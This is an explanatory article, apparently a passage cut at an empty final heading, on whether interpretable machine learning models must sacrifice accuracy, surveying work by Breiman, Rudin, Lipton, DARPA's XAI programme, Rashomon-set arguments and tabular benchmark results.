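# The trade-off between understanding an AI system and its accuracy or other performance

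## What is meant by understanding an AI system and by its accuracy

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the claim that AI systems people can understand make more mistakes than systems they cannot. Statisticians were discussing it by the 1990s, and machine learning researchers later took it up. It is now raised when a hospital, court or bank considers a system whose outputs nobody there can explain. People also claim that understandable systems are slower or can do less. Whether these claims hold depends largely on what "understand" and "accurate" mean, and each word has more than one meaning.

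### Learning from examples

Most AI systems today use machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a person. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour 2024) gives the example of a website whose developers want to detect offensive posts. They collect past posts, each labelled 1 for offensive or 0 for not. A learning algorithm then searches a large set of candidate models, each a different way of turning the features of a post into a 0 or a 1, and picks the one with the lowest loss. Loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the recorded labels. In the simplest version, it is the share of posts that the model gets wrong.

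A flexible enough model can achieve a low loss on the posts it learned from by fitting every quirk in them, and then do badly on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. So developers set part of the data aside, train the model on the rest, and score it only on the part they set aside. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz define predictive accuracy as the average loss on data that the model had no access to during training, so a lower loss means higher accuracy.

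The statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two such tests from his consulting for the US Environmental Protection Agency. One project tried to forecast the next day's ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. Breiman's team trained the model on five years of readings and tested it on the next two, and the project failed because the final model gave too many false alarms. The other project tried to tell whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a kind of chemical fingerprint. The team had 30,000 compounds and set aside 5,000 of them at random for testing. A decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. The chlorine test measured how well the model did on compounds drawn from the same collection as its training data, whereas the ozone test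 measured how well the model did in years after its training data ended.

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

An interpretable model is one that a person can follow from input to output. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

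- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the entire model. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

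share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of length. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Anyone can apply the result with a pencil, and anyone can see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the present charge. Rudin points out that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, leaves out the same thing, and that many judges may not know it.

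A neural network passes its input through layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies numbers by learned weights, adds them up and passes the results on. A network that sorts photographs can have millions of these weights. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, have billions or more. Such a network is called an opaque model, or black box, because someone with the file can read every weight and still not understand how the network reaches its outputs. A single weight seldom corresponds to anything a person could name.

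Random forests, which Breiman invented, fall in between. Each consists of perhaps a hundred decision trees that vote on the answer. A patient reader could follow any one tree, but Breiman thought that tracing how a hundred of them produced a majority was a Herculean task.

People also use "black box", confusingly, for a model that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, and Rudin concluded from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. Publishing it would reveal a trade secret but would not make the model less accurate, so secrecy has no bearing on the trade-off. The trade-off concerns only models that remain hard to understand even with full access to them.

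Whether people can read a model depends on its size as well as its type. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that an unwieldy list of rules, a deep decision tree or a linear formula with a great many terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Three things that people call understanding

Someone who claims to understand an AI system may mean that they can follow the whole model, that they know why it produced a particular output, or that they can predict what it will do next. Gunning (2016) listed these three kinds of understanding as separate things to measure in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides that presented a planned programme on the subject to researchers. The programme was run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

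Lipton calls a whole model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability is a looser standard that requires only that each part of the model make sense by itself, as when each weight in a linear formula shows how strongly one factor counts. Even these weights can mislead. Lipton notes that in a formula for the risk of flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who saw only the positive weight could wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

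Understanding why a model gave one particular output is easier than understanding the whole model. Suppose a bank uses a decision tree with thousands of branches. Nobody can keep the whole tree in mind, but a single applicant who is refused passes through perhaps a dozen questions, and the answers fully explain how the model reached that refusal. They don't explain why the pattern the model relies on exists in the world. The rule list above, for example, shows that a man of 19 is predicted to be arrested because of his age and sex, but not why such men are arrested more often. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding how the model works and "explainability" for the further step of connecting its workings to what is known about the subject. The paper also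 notes that physicists often use the words interchangeably, as do many others.

People may be able to predict what a system will do without knowing how it works inside. A person who has used the same spam filter for years can often guess which messages it will catch. Researchers also use prediction to test whether people can follow a model, but they show participants the model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and measured the share of correct answers. An earlier study that it cites asked people to estimate a linear model's output and measured their error. There is no standard protocol, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

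A person who can follow a whole model can also work out the reason for any output and, given time, predict the next one. But someone who can do either of those things can't necessarily follow the whole model. A claim that making a model understandable makes it less accurate could therefore be true for the strict sense of understanding but not for the looser ones, which is why Lipton asked people to define interpretability before making claims about it. Ten years later, few have done so, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of many kinds of model, still calls the concept ill-defined. In practice, it limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect each one whole.

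### Explanations produced afterwards

Everything so far concerns what Lipton calls transparency, a property of the model itself. Lipton's other sense of interpretability is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an opaque model's output afterwards without changing the model. The explanation may be a sentence, a list of similar past cases ("this tumour resembles these malignant ones"), or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result. It may also be a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one, either for all cases or only for those close to the one in question.

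The method is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged, so no accuracy is lost. Fazelpour therefore says that no trade-off arises in such cases. But the method's account of the model may not be true.

Rudin thinks a simple explanation of an opaque model cannot be entirely true, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and people cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match most of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record and never use race. In the American data Rudin has worked with, both factors are correlated with race, so an imitation that used race could reproduce most of the model's predictions and yield the explanation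 "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin believes something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Saliency maps, by contrast, leave too much out. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

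Rudin's argument is sound for an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but it does not apply to narrower statements. For example, anyone with access to an opaque model can check exactly whether "with $1,000 less debt, this application would have succeeded" by changing the figure and running the model again. Such explanations need not be false, though Rudin objects to them on other grounds.

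Explanations in words deserve the most suspicion because readers can easily mistake fluency for accuracy. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and another learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. That training did not guarantee that the explanations faithfully described why the first model chose its moves. A similar doubt applies to the written reasoning that today's language models produce while working towards an answer. Although this text comes before the answer, it too may not match the computation that determined the answer.

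### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

The question of how much accuracy to give up for simplicity is older than machine learning. A straight line drawn through a scatter of points is simple but misses most of them, while a wiggly curve can pass through every one. Grote and Buchholz trace several decades of debate over this trade-off among philosophers and statisticians. Accuracy needed little defence where the aim was to predict, but simplicity was much harder to justify. Grote and Buchholz remark that people now tend to take the value of interpretability for granted. Simpler models are usually easier to follow, though simplicity and interpretability are not quite the same thing.

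The modern version of the trade-off had its name by 1999, when Plate published *Accuracy Versus Interpretability in Flexible Modeling*. Plate noted that flexible statistical models are often extremely hard to interpret. An additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, is much easier to interpret because a reader can consider the inputs one at a time. But it cannot be accurate when the effect of one input depends on another, as when a drug helps only patients of a certain age. Plate proposed a way of "implementing a tradeoff", in the words of the full title, between accuracy and interpretability.

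Two years later Breiman made the conflict famous by dividing statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% assumed a simple, readable form for the process behind their data and then drew conclusions from it. The other 2%, including Breiman, treated that process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted. He thought the majority had taken the field in the wrong direction, but he also saw the value of readable models. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree about delays in criminal trials, in which one branch corresponded to a slow district. As he was leaving, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in that district were causing delays.

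Breiman graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. On each of the ten data sets he reported, the forest made fewer errors than the single tree, with a wide gap for handwritten digits (6.2% against 17.1%) and a narrow one for diabetes (24.2% against 25.3%). He concluded that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the result later. Rudin has since disputed that conclusion. Breiman's article also contains some support for the opposing view, because it describes how often quite different models predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories of one event, and researchers now use "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin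 of the best.

The most familiar version of the trade-off comes from DARPA. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), its call for proposals for the XAI programme, issued on 10 August, the agency asserted an "inherent tension" between explainability and "machine learning performance (predictive accuracy)". The next day Gunning, who ran the programme, showed prospective researchers a chart with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning was high on accuracy and low on explainability, and decision trees were the reverse. The chart has been copied since, and Fazelpour calls it a widely shared illustration of the trade-off.

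DARPA's chart plotted no data. Rudin, who took it to be part of the announcement, objected to this and to the lack of units on either axis. DARPA never really claimed otherwise, and its 2016 slides have the word "notional" beside the explainability axis. In 2019 Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, called the chart "a notional graph" and wrote only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. The chart sketched a problem that the agency wanted to fund people to solve, and much of its later authority came from repetition. Gunning's update of November 2017 changed the label on the vertical axis from "prediction accuracy" to "learning performance".

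A sketch without data is not evidence against the trade-off either, and it leaves open most of what someone choosing a system would need to know. The first open question is whether the conflict is real, which depends on how much less accurate the best interpretable model is than the best model of any kind. Researchers call this difference the price of interpretability. The second is whether accuracy stands for performance, as DARPA's brackets and relabelled axis imply. Accuracy on held-out data measures agreement with recorded answers, whereas performance in the ordinary sense is how well a system serves its purpose in the place and with the people that use it. The third is how to choose, and who should choose, when a more accurate system would serve people better but nobody can explain its outputs.

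## When understanding and accuracy really conflict

Whether understanding and accuracy conflict in a particular case depends on how two sets of models overlap. Fazelpour writes H for all the models that a developer could choose from and H_C for those that also meet some further requirement, in this case that people can follow them. Every model in H_C is also in H, so the best model in H_C can at most equal the best model in H:

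lowest loss in H_C ≥ lowest loss in H.

The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the performance lost by requiring an interpretable model. The gap can be zero, and the inequality holds for any restricted set of models, such as those whose weights are all even numbers. It therefore gives no reason to expect a large loss, or any loss. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that the trade-off exists. They contrast it with a dispute about algorithmic fairness, where researchers have proved that two popular statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible. A similar proof about interpretability would be hard to construct while the word has no agreed definition.

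### How large a gap counts as a conflict

The Rashomon set matters here because developers seldom care about tiny differences in accuracy. Someone has to choose the set's tolerance, which is how far a model's accuracy can fall below that of the best model. A drop of 1–3% is typical, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). Understanding and accuracy conflict only if the set contains no interpretable model.

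Suppose the best model of any kind is wrong in 10% of cases, and the developer will tolerate an error rate up to one percentage point higher to get an interpretable model. If the best interpretable model is wrong in 10.6% of cases, the developer can have both understanding and acceptable accuracy. If it is wrong in 13%, the developer has to choose. Whether there is a conflict depends on the tolerance as well as on the models, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about it. One extra percentage point of error may not matter for film recommendations, but in a screening programme for a million people it means 10,000 more mistakes.

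The phrase "price of interpretability" comes from *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019), where it refers to a curve showing the lowest error a model can reach at each level of complexity a reader will accept. The paper measures complexity by the number of small steps needed to build the model, such as adding one question to a decision tree or one term to a formula.

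Counting steps misses part of what makes a model easy to follow. "The Price of Interpretability" illustrates this with a formula that estimates a child's age. On rescaled measurements, the formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, and its mean squared error is 0.25. If a reader starts from zero and adds the height term first, the error falls from 2.04 to 1.13, and then to 0.25 with the weight term. If the reader adds the weight term first, the error jumps to 4.74, because older children are heavier and the formula subtracts for weight. Both orders take two steps, but only the first makes sense throughout. Someone who required every step to make sense would accept fewer models than someone who only counted terms, so a stricter definition of "interpretable" can never reduce the accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model, and it may increase it.

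### Why scarce data can reverse the ranking

The inequality compares the best model in each set, but developers don't know which model that is. A learning algorithm has to choose a model using a limited number of examples, and it may choose badly. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) therefore splits the error of a learned model into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, which no amount of data can remove. Estimation error is the extra error from not finding that model. Restricting the choice to interpretable models never reduces approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit the quirks of the training data.

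Some invented figures show how the ranking can change:

| | Error from the model's form | Error from scarce data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, little data | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Interpretable model, little data | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Any model, ample data | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Interpretable model, ample data | 4% | 0.3% | 4.3% |

With little data, requiring an interpretable model adds 2 points of one kind of error and removes 4 points of another, so the interpretable model is more accurate. With ample data, the requirement still adds 2 points but removes only 0.7, so the interpretable model is less accurate.

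How much data is enough depends on how flexible the models are. Statisticians measure flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a set of models can fit perfectly however they are labeled. Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard result in which the upper limit on estimation error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. Halving this limit takes four times as much data. At that rate, the fall from 6% to 1% in the table would take 36 times as much.

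This is a worst-case limit, and large neural networks often do much better. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cite theoretical work suggesting that such networks often don't overfit even when they have more adjustable numbers than training examples. Scarce data favour a small set of models, but the models in a small set aren't necessarily interpretable. For example, penalising large weights in a neural network shrinks the set without making the network easier to understand. Scarce data are therefore a good reason not to assume that an opaque model will be more accurate, but a weaker reason to expect that an interpretable one will be.

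The inequality also takes the data as fixed, but people who can read a model sometimes improve the data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes trying to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from repair tickets and from cable records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. But the power company's engineers could read the formula, and their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data and refine the problem. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said that the simple models then became much more accurate than the opaque ones had ever been. An opaque model could also learn from the corrected data, but it was the readable model that helped people find the errors.

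### The argument that a simple, accurate model usually exists

Rudin and her colleague Semenova make a bolder claim. They argue that on a wide range of problems the Rashomon set contains an interpretable model, even if nobody has found it yet. The argument has four premises:

1. On these problems, the Rashomon set is large.
2. Close to any complicated model there is a simpler one that makes nearly the same predictions.
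3. Models that make nearly the same predictions have nearly the same loss.
4. The simpler models are ones that people can follow.

If the first three are true, a large Rashomon set will contain simple models, and the fourth makes those models interpretable.

Some of the evidence for large Rashomon sets dates from the time of Breiman's article. Rudin points to a published comment on the article by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. His additive scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

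Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, fitted decision trees of increasing depth or polynomials of increasing degree to 52 public data sets. In all of them, as the models grew, the error fell and then levelled off beyond a certain size, while the share of models that were nearly as good as the best went down. But the study only compared small trees and polynomials with larger ones, so a quite different kind of model might have done better.

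Measuring a Rashomon set directly is usually impractical. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, suggests running several very different algorithms instead. If they all score about the same, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. This rule of thumb is easy to apply, but it rests on a correlation and can be wrong in a given case.

To show why size matters, Semenova and colleagues imagine 100,000 models, of which 1% are good. If 526 of the models are simple, and these are scattered at random, the chance that at least one is good is over 99%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes 5,156 simple ones to reach the same confidence. They acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, so their main result relies on the second and third premises instead. Rudin illustrates this with a wiggly polynomial curve. Smoothing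 out its smaller wiggles changes its predictions slightly, and if the change in loss is within the tolerance, the smoother curve also belongs to the Rashomon set. The guarantee is weak in that it concerns accuracy on all future cases, which nobody can observe, and Semenova and colleagues say that its key assumption cannot be checked.

### What noise has to do with it

On this account, Rashomon sets tend to be large because the world is noisy. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again within two years depends partly on whether they happen to find a job, which no record made at release could contain.

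Noise in the labels brings models' measured error rates closer together. Suppose one model is wrong in 4% of cases and another in 8%, and a random quarter of the labels are then flipped. The first model now disagrees with 27% of the labels and the second with 29%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2, so with a tolerance of 3 points the second model is now in the Rashomon set, though its predictions haven't changed.

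What this means depends on the source of the noise. If the outcomes themselves are partly random, the two models are now almost equally useful. If the noise comes from clerical errors, the second model is still wrong about the facts twice as often as the first, and the noisy labels hide much of the difference. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy, and they suspect a mixture of causes.

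Their own explanation follows an analyst's decisions. Noise makes a model's score on one sample a worse guide to its score on the next. The analyst sees that complicated models do well on the training data but badly on the validation data, and so switches to a simpler kind. When the researchers added noise to four data sets, the decision trees with the best validation scores were shallower. They then showed, on 19 data sets, that good models make up a larger share of the simpler kinds. With so many good models to choose from, the analyst may find one that is simpler still.

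But a larger share does not show that the best simple model is as good as the best complicated one. The share is larger for simple kinds of model because complicated kinds contain so many more bad models. Evidence about how the best models compare comes from the analyst's own validation scores, which depend on the amount of data, as in the table above. With enough examples, a complicated model can do better even on a noisy problem. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

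### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin replies that the dilemma seldom arises when there are many good models (the Rashomon effect), because some of them are likely to be simple.

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because of the simple models he used, which were linear formulas and trees grown by CART, a method he had helped invent in 1984. A linear formula that includes age has to make risk rise or fall steadily with age, but the risk of rearrest falls and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper. CART builds a tree by rules of thumb and never checks whether the finished tree is the best of its size, and Rudin thinks Breiman mistook its limits for the limits of decision trees in general. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, and for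 some data sets they can list every good one.

This is a convincing criticism of the comparison between forests and single trees, though only tests can show how often an optimised tree is as accurate as the forest. Rudin also limits her claim to noisy problems. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not one of them, because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a model can in principle be right every time. She accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, but says they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems.

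Dziugaite and colleagues describe a mechanism that fits this division. When a flexible set of models includes a nearly perfect one, its estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples, rather than to the square root of that number. The flexible set then needs far less data to become more accurate than the interpretable set.

Language fits the division less well. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem, because several words could usually come next, but very large networks do it far better than simple models. Noise alone evidently doesn't make simple models competitive. How much there is to learn beneath the noise, and how much data there is to learn it from, also matter.

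A large Rashomon set makes it harder to learn about the world from a model. Rudin points out that a factor can be important in one good model and unimportant in another. A person may follow every step of an interpretable model and still learn only how that model works, because an equally accurate one might rely on different factors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for explanations of neural networks and responds by restricting the Rashomon set during training.

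### Models too complex to simplify, or too hard to find

Crook and colleagues argue only that for some real-world tasks, making a model perform better necessarily makes it harder to explain. They would be right if even one such task existed, and Rudin could still be right about most models used in courts and banks.

Crook and colleagues' main evidence is the history of machine learning. For decades, researchers in image recognition and language processing designed features by hand or extracted simple ones automatically, and the results were poor. Performance improved greatly once neural networks began to learn their own features from large amounts of data. Crook and colleagues conclude that these fields contain "hidden patterns", meaning complicated combinations of inputs that simple models are unlikely to capture. Decades of failure don't prove that no accurate simple model exists, but most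 claims in this debate about whether such a model exists rest on weaker evidence.

People may also know what matters but be unable to write it down. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but the computer receives the brightness of each pixel, and nobody knows how to define a cat in those terms. Even if experts could define some of the useful features, there might be far too many to build by hand. Rudin recommends going back and forth between the data and the experts until a good, readable model emerges. This works well when the inputs already mean something to people, such as age or number of past offences, but much less well when they are pixels.

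Crook and colleagues also attack the Rashomon argument, saying that nobody has rigorously justified its assumptions that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. This is too harsh on the second assumption, which Semenova and colleagues proved under stated conditions. But nobody has shown how often real problems meet those conditions. Like Lipton, Crook and colleagues add that a decision tree stops being readable if it has to grow very large to be accurate.

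Finally, an interpretable model may exist but be practically impossible to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three alternatives, such as "approve the loan if the applicant has a job and no defaults, or owns a home and has savings, or has a guarantor". People can read such rules easily. Yet computer scientists have shown that no algorithm can reliably learn rules in this form in a reasonable time as the number of features grows, unless a widely held conjecture in their field is false. An algorithm can efficiently learn an equivalent rule if it may write it as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "this or that or the other". With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 8 million such conditions to choose from, and the finished rule may be too long for anyone to follow. The short rule is just as accurate, because both rules give the same answer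 in every case, but requiring the algorithm to produce the short one makes the learning problem intractable.

These results concern the hardest cases, and Rudin's optimised trees show that many practical cases are easier. Still, finding an accurate interpretable model takes time. Crook and colleagues propose treating time as a third quantity alongside performance and explainability. In a fixed amount of time, a team may have to trade performance against explainability, while more time can improve both. They add that a fair comparison would give the same amount of time to a team that trains an opaque model and then works out how it functions. Rudin seldom considers that option when arguing for interpretable models.

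### When a simple rule is also less fair

A simple model can be less equitable than a more complex one, a drawback that the price of interpretability does not measure. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) consider an institution that ranks applicants and admits the top ones. They judge the ranking by efficiency, the average quality of the people admitted, and equity, the share of them who come from a disadvantaged group. They prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is at least as good on both measures however many people the institution admits, and strictly better on both for some number of admissions.

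The proof depends on several assumptions:

- An applicant's quality depends on their features and not on their group.
- The better a combination of features, the more common it is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average quality by coincidence.
- A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does, and scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average quality. At least one cell must mix applicants of different quality.

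Suppose a college looks only at exams and ignores essays. In this invented example, 90 applicants have strong exams. Of these, 60 are from the advantaged group, 40 of them with strong essays, and 30 are from the disadvantaged group, 12 of them with strong essays. Applicants with strong exams have a quality of 10 if their essays are also strong and 6 if they are not. The simple rule treats all 90 alike. If the college has 12 places and draws names at random, it will admit 4 disadvantaged applicants on average, and the average quality will be about 8.3. If it instead first admits the 12 disadvantaged applicants with strong exams and essays, average quality rises to 10 and everyone admitted is from the disadvantaged group. If the college has 90 places, the two rules admit the same people.

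The better rule in this example uses group membership to put 12 applicants ahead of 40 others who are exactly as good. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this in their model but recognise that the law forbids it for some kinds of group. Their theorem also doesn't imply that the most accurate rule is the fairest. If the college read everyone's essays and admitted the best 52 applicants, their average quality would be 10, but only 23% of them would be disadvantaged, compared with 33% under the exam-only rule.

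They prove a second result about rules that ignore group membership. In the example, the average quality of applicants with strong exams is about 8.7 in the advantaged group and 7.6 in the disadvantaged one. A college that cares only about quality and doesn't read essays can therefore do better by favouring the advantaged group. If it read the essays, an applicant's group would add no information, so simplifying the rule is what gives the college a reason to discriminate.

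These results don't contradict the Rashomon argument. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a simple rule can be improved, but not that the improvement is large, so the rule may still be within a point of the best. Their model also assumes that the true quality of every kind of applicant is known, whereas a real institution has to estimate it from limited data. And the theorem covers only rules that group applicants into cells of this kind, so it may not apply to an additive scorecard that gives points for every feature, even if the scorecard is perfectly readable. The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, namely that leaving out relevant information can harm the people whom a simple rule was supposed to protect.

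### Two conditions for a genuine trade-off

Even when a more understandable AI system performs worse, people don't always face a dilemma. Grote and Buchholz say that a trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be met and a hard choice between them. A choice is hard in this sense when each option is better than the other in some relevant respect.

The first condition fails whenever an interpretable model lies in the Rashomon set. Grote and Buchholz think this can happen when the data come as meaningful features, as in Rudin's short list of rules for predicting arrests. The condition may also hold at first and fail later, if researchers learn which parts of a breakthrough opaque model matter and build a simpler model that predicts almost as well.

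The second condition fails when one aim clearly matters more. Grote and Buchholz's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment, and they are far from understanding how proteins fold anyway, so for now they should use the most accurate model available. But Grote and Buchholz also call understanding a fundamental goal of science, so the choice is easy only once someone has decided that AlphaFold's purpose is prediction. They use examples like this to argue that some of these choices need no moral values, but whether that is true depends on who sets the purpose and how.

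Medical imaging is a harder case, because a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient and a doctor also needs to know when to distrust the system. The networks that perform best in training conditions are usually opaque. Grote and Buchholz describe a compromise for breast scans: a neural network that learns typical parts of lesion images, compares a new scan with them and highlights the areas it has matched. It is nearly as accurate as the best systems. They admit that this changes what "interpretable" means, because the model is still a deep neural network. A doctor can follow the comparison but not the calculations that produced it, so whether accuracy and understanding conflict here depends on which of the two the doctor needs to follow.

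## How much accuracy interpretable models give up in tests

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how much accuracy interpretable models give up, scoring many kinds of model on the same data sets. Most of these benchmarks use tables, with a row for each person or object and a column for each feature, such as age or income. Rudin's claim that simple models usually suffice is mainly about this kind of data.

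### Very small models

In an early estimate recounted in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of far more complex ones across a popular collection of public data sets. He measured predictive power as the improvement over always guessing the most common answer. If that guess is wrong in 30% of cases and the best model is wrong in 10%, a simple model with 90% of the best model's improvement is wrong in 12%, a difference that only some users would accept.

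INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a larger comparison, which used 90 data sets. The researchers limited decision trees, lists of rules and logistic regressions to seven elements, on the theory that people can keep only about seven things in mind. They compared the best of these small models with the best opaque model on each data set. The opaque models were neural networks, random forests, support vector machines (which can draw curved boundaries between classes) and versions of the simple models with more than 50 elements.

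The best opaque model did better on 69% of the data sets, by a small margin on most of them and a very large one on a few. On the other 31%, the small interpretable models did at least as well. Members of the research team nevertheless wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that a company could use an interpretable model "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the data sets. That is true only if small losses are ignored.

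The design slightly favoured the opaque models, because the researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, and there were more opaque candidates. But they left out boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small trees and were then among the most accurate methods for tables. They also left out additive models, which have more than seven elements but are still readable. Their result is therefore about how much accuracy very small models give up.

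In one study, researchers trained small models to match the best opaque model's predictions instead of the recorded labels. These models were slightly more accurate on average than small models trained on the labels, perhaps because the opaque model had filtered out some noise. In such cases, a developer can use an opaque model to train a readable one and then discard the opaque model.

### Additive models

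An additive model can be much more accurate than a seven-element model and still be readable. The most successful type is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It uses many tiny trees to learn a curve for each feature, which a reader can view on a graph. It may also add a few terms for pairs of features.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tables of data, in 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. Additive models could win on some tables, which would rule out a strict trade-off, and still be less accurate on average.

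*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 data tables that its organisers keep updating, shows the average loss. The table below gives some of its results from June 2025. "Tuned" means the researchers tried many settings and averaged the best versions.

| Model | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was | Training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network (tuned) | 1569 | 6.4% | 6,565 seconds |
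| LightGBM, boosted trees (tuned) | 1532 | 8.3% | 417 seconds |
| EBM (tuned) | 1292 | 14.4% | 1,332 seconds |
| EBM (standard settings) | 1202 | 16.0% | 4.7 seconds |
| Linear model (tuned) | 919 | 30.6% | 47 seconds |

An Elo lead of 240 points, like LightGBM's over the tuned EBM, corresponds to winning about four contests in five. Elo ratings don't measure the margin of each win, so the third column is more useful for judging how much accuracy is lost. It shows how far each model fell short of the best method on each data set, on average. From these figures, the EBM's error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's, and the linear model's was about 32% higher.

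These results partly support Rudin's reply to Breiman, because additive models recover most, but not all, of the accuracy that linear models lose. They probably fall short because they have difficulty with combined effects, as Plate noted. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models are still competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

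### Choosing among interpretable models

A developer who has decided on an interpretable model still has to choose which kind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports the largest comparison of such models, testing 16 methods on 216 tables of data. It includes no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy interpretable models give up by comparison, but it does show how much accuracy a developer can lose by choosing a poor interpretable method.

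EBMs did best on the 137 tables where the task was to predict a quantity. A group of methods that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came second, and linear models were near the bottom. On the other 79 tables, where the task was to sort cases into two classes, EBMs had a slight lead and a method called naive Bayes did badly, but the rest were hard to rank. The researchers then tried to predict which method would do best from a table's size, noise and other properties. This worked only for the tables where the task was to predict a quantity, so a developer with a classification problem has little choice but to try several methods.

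The comparison also tested GOSDT, an algorithm that grows the kind of optimised decision tree Rudin recommends. Its trees were much smaller than the standard method's, which helps a reader. But they were about as accurate as the standard trees, or slightly less so, and didn't close the accuracy gap with a random forest.

### Tabular foundation models

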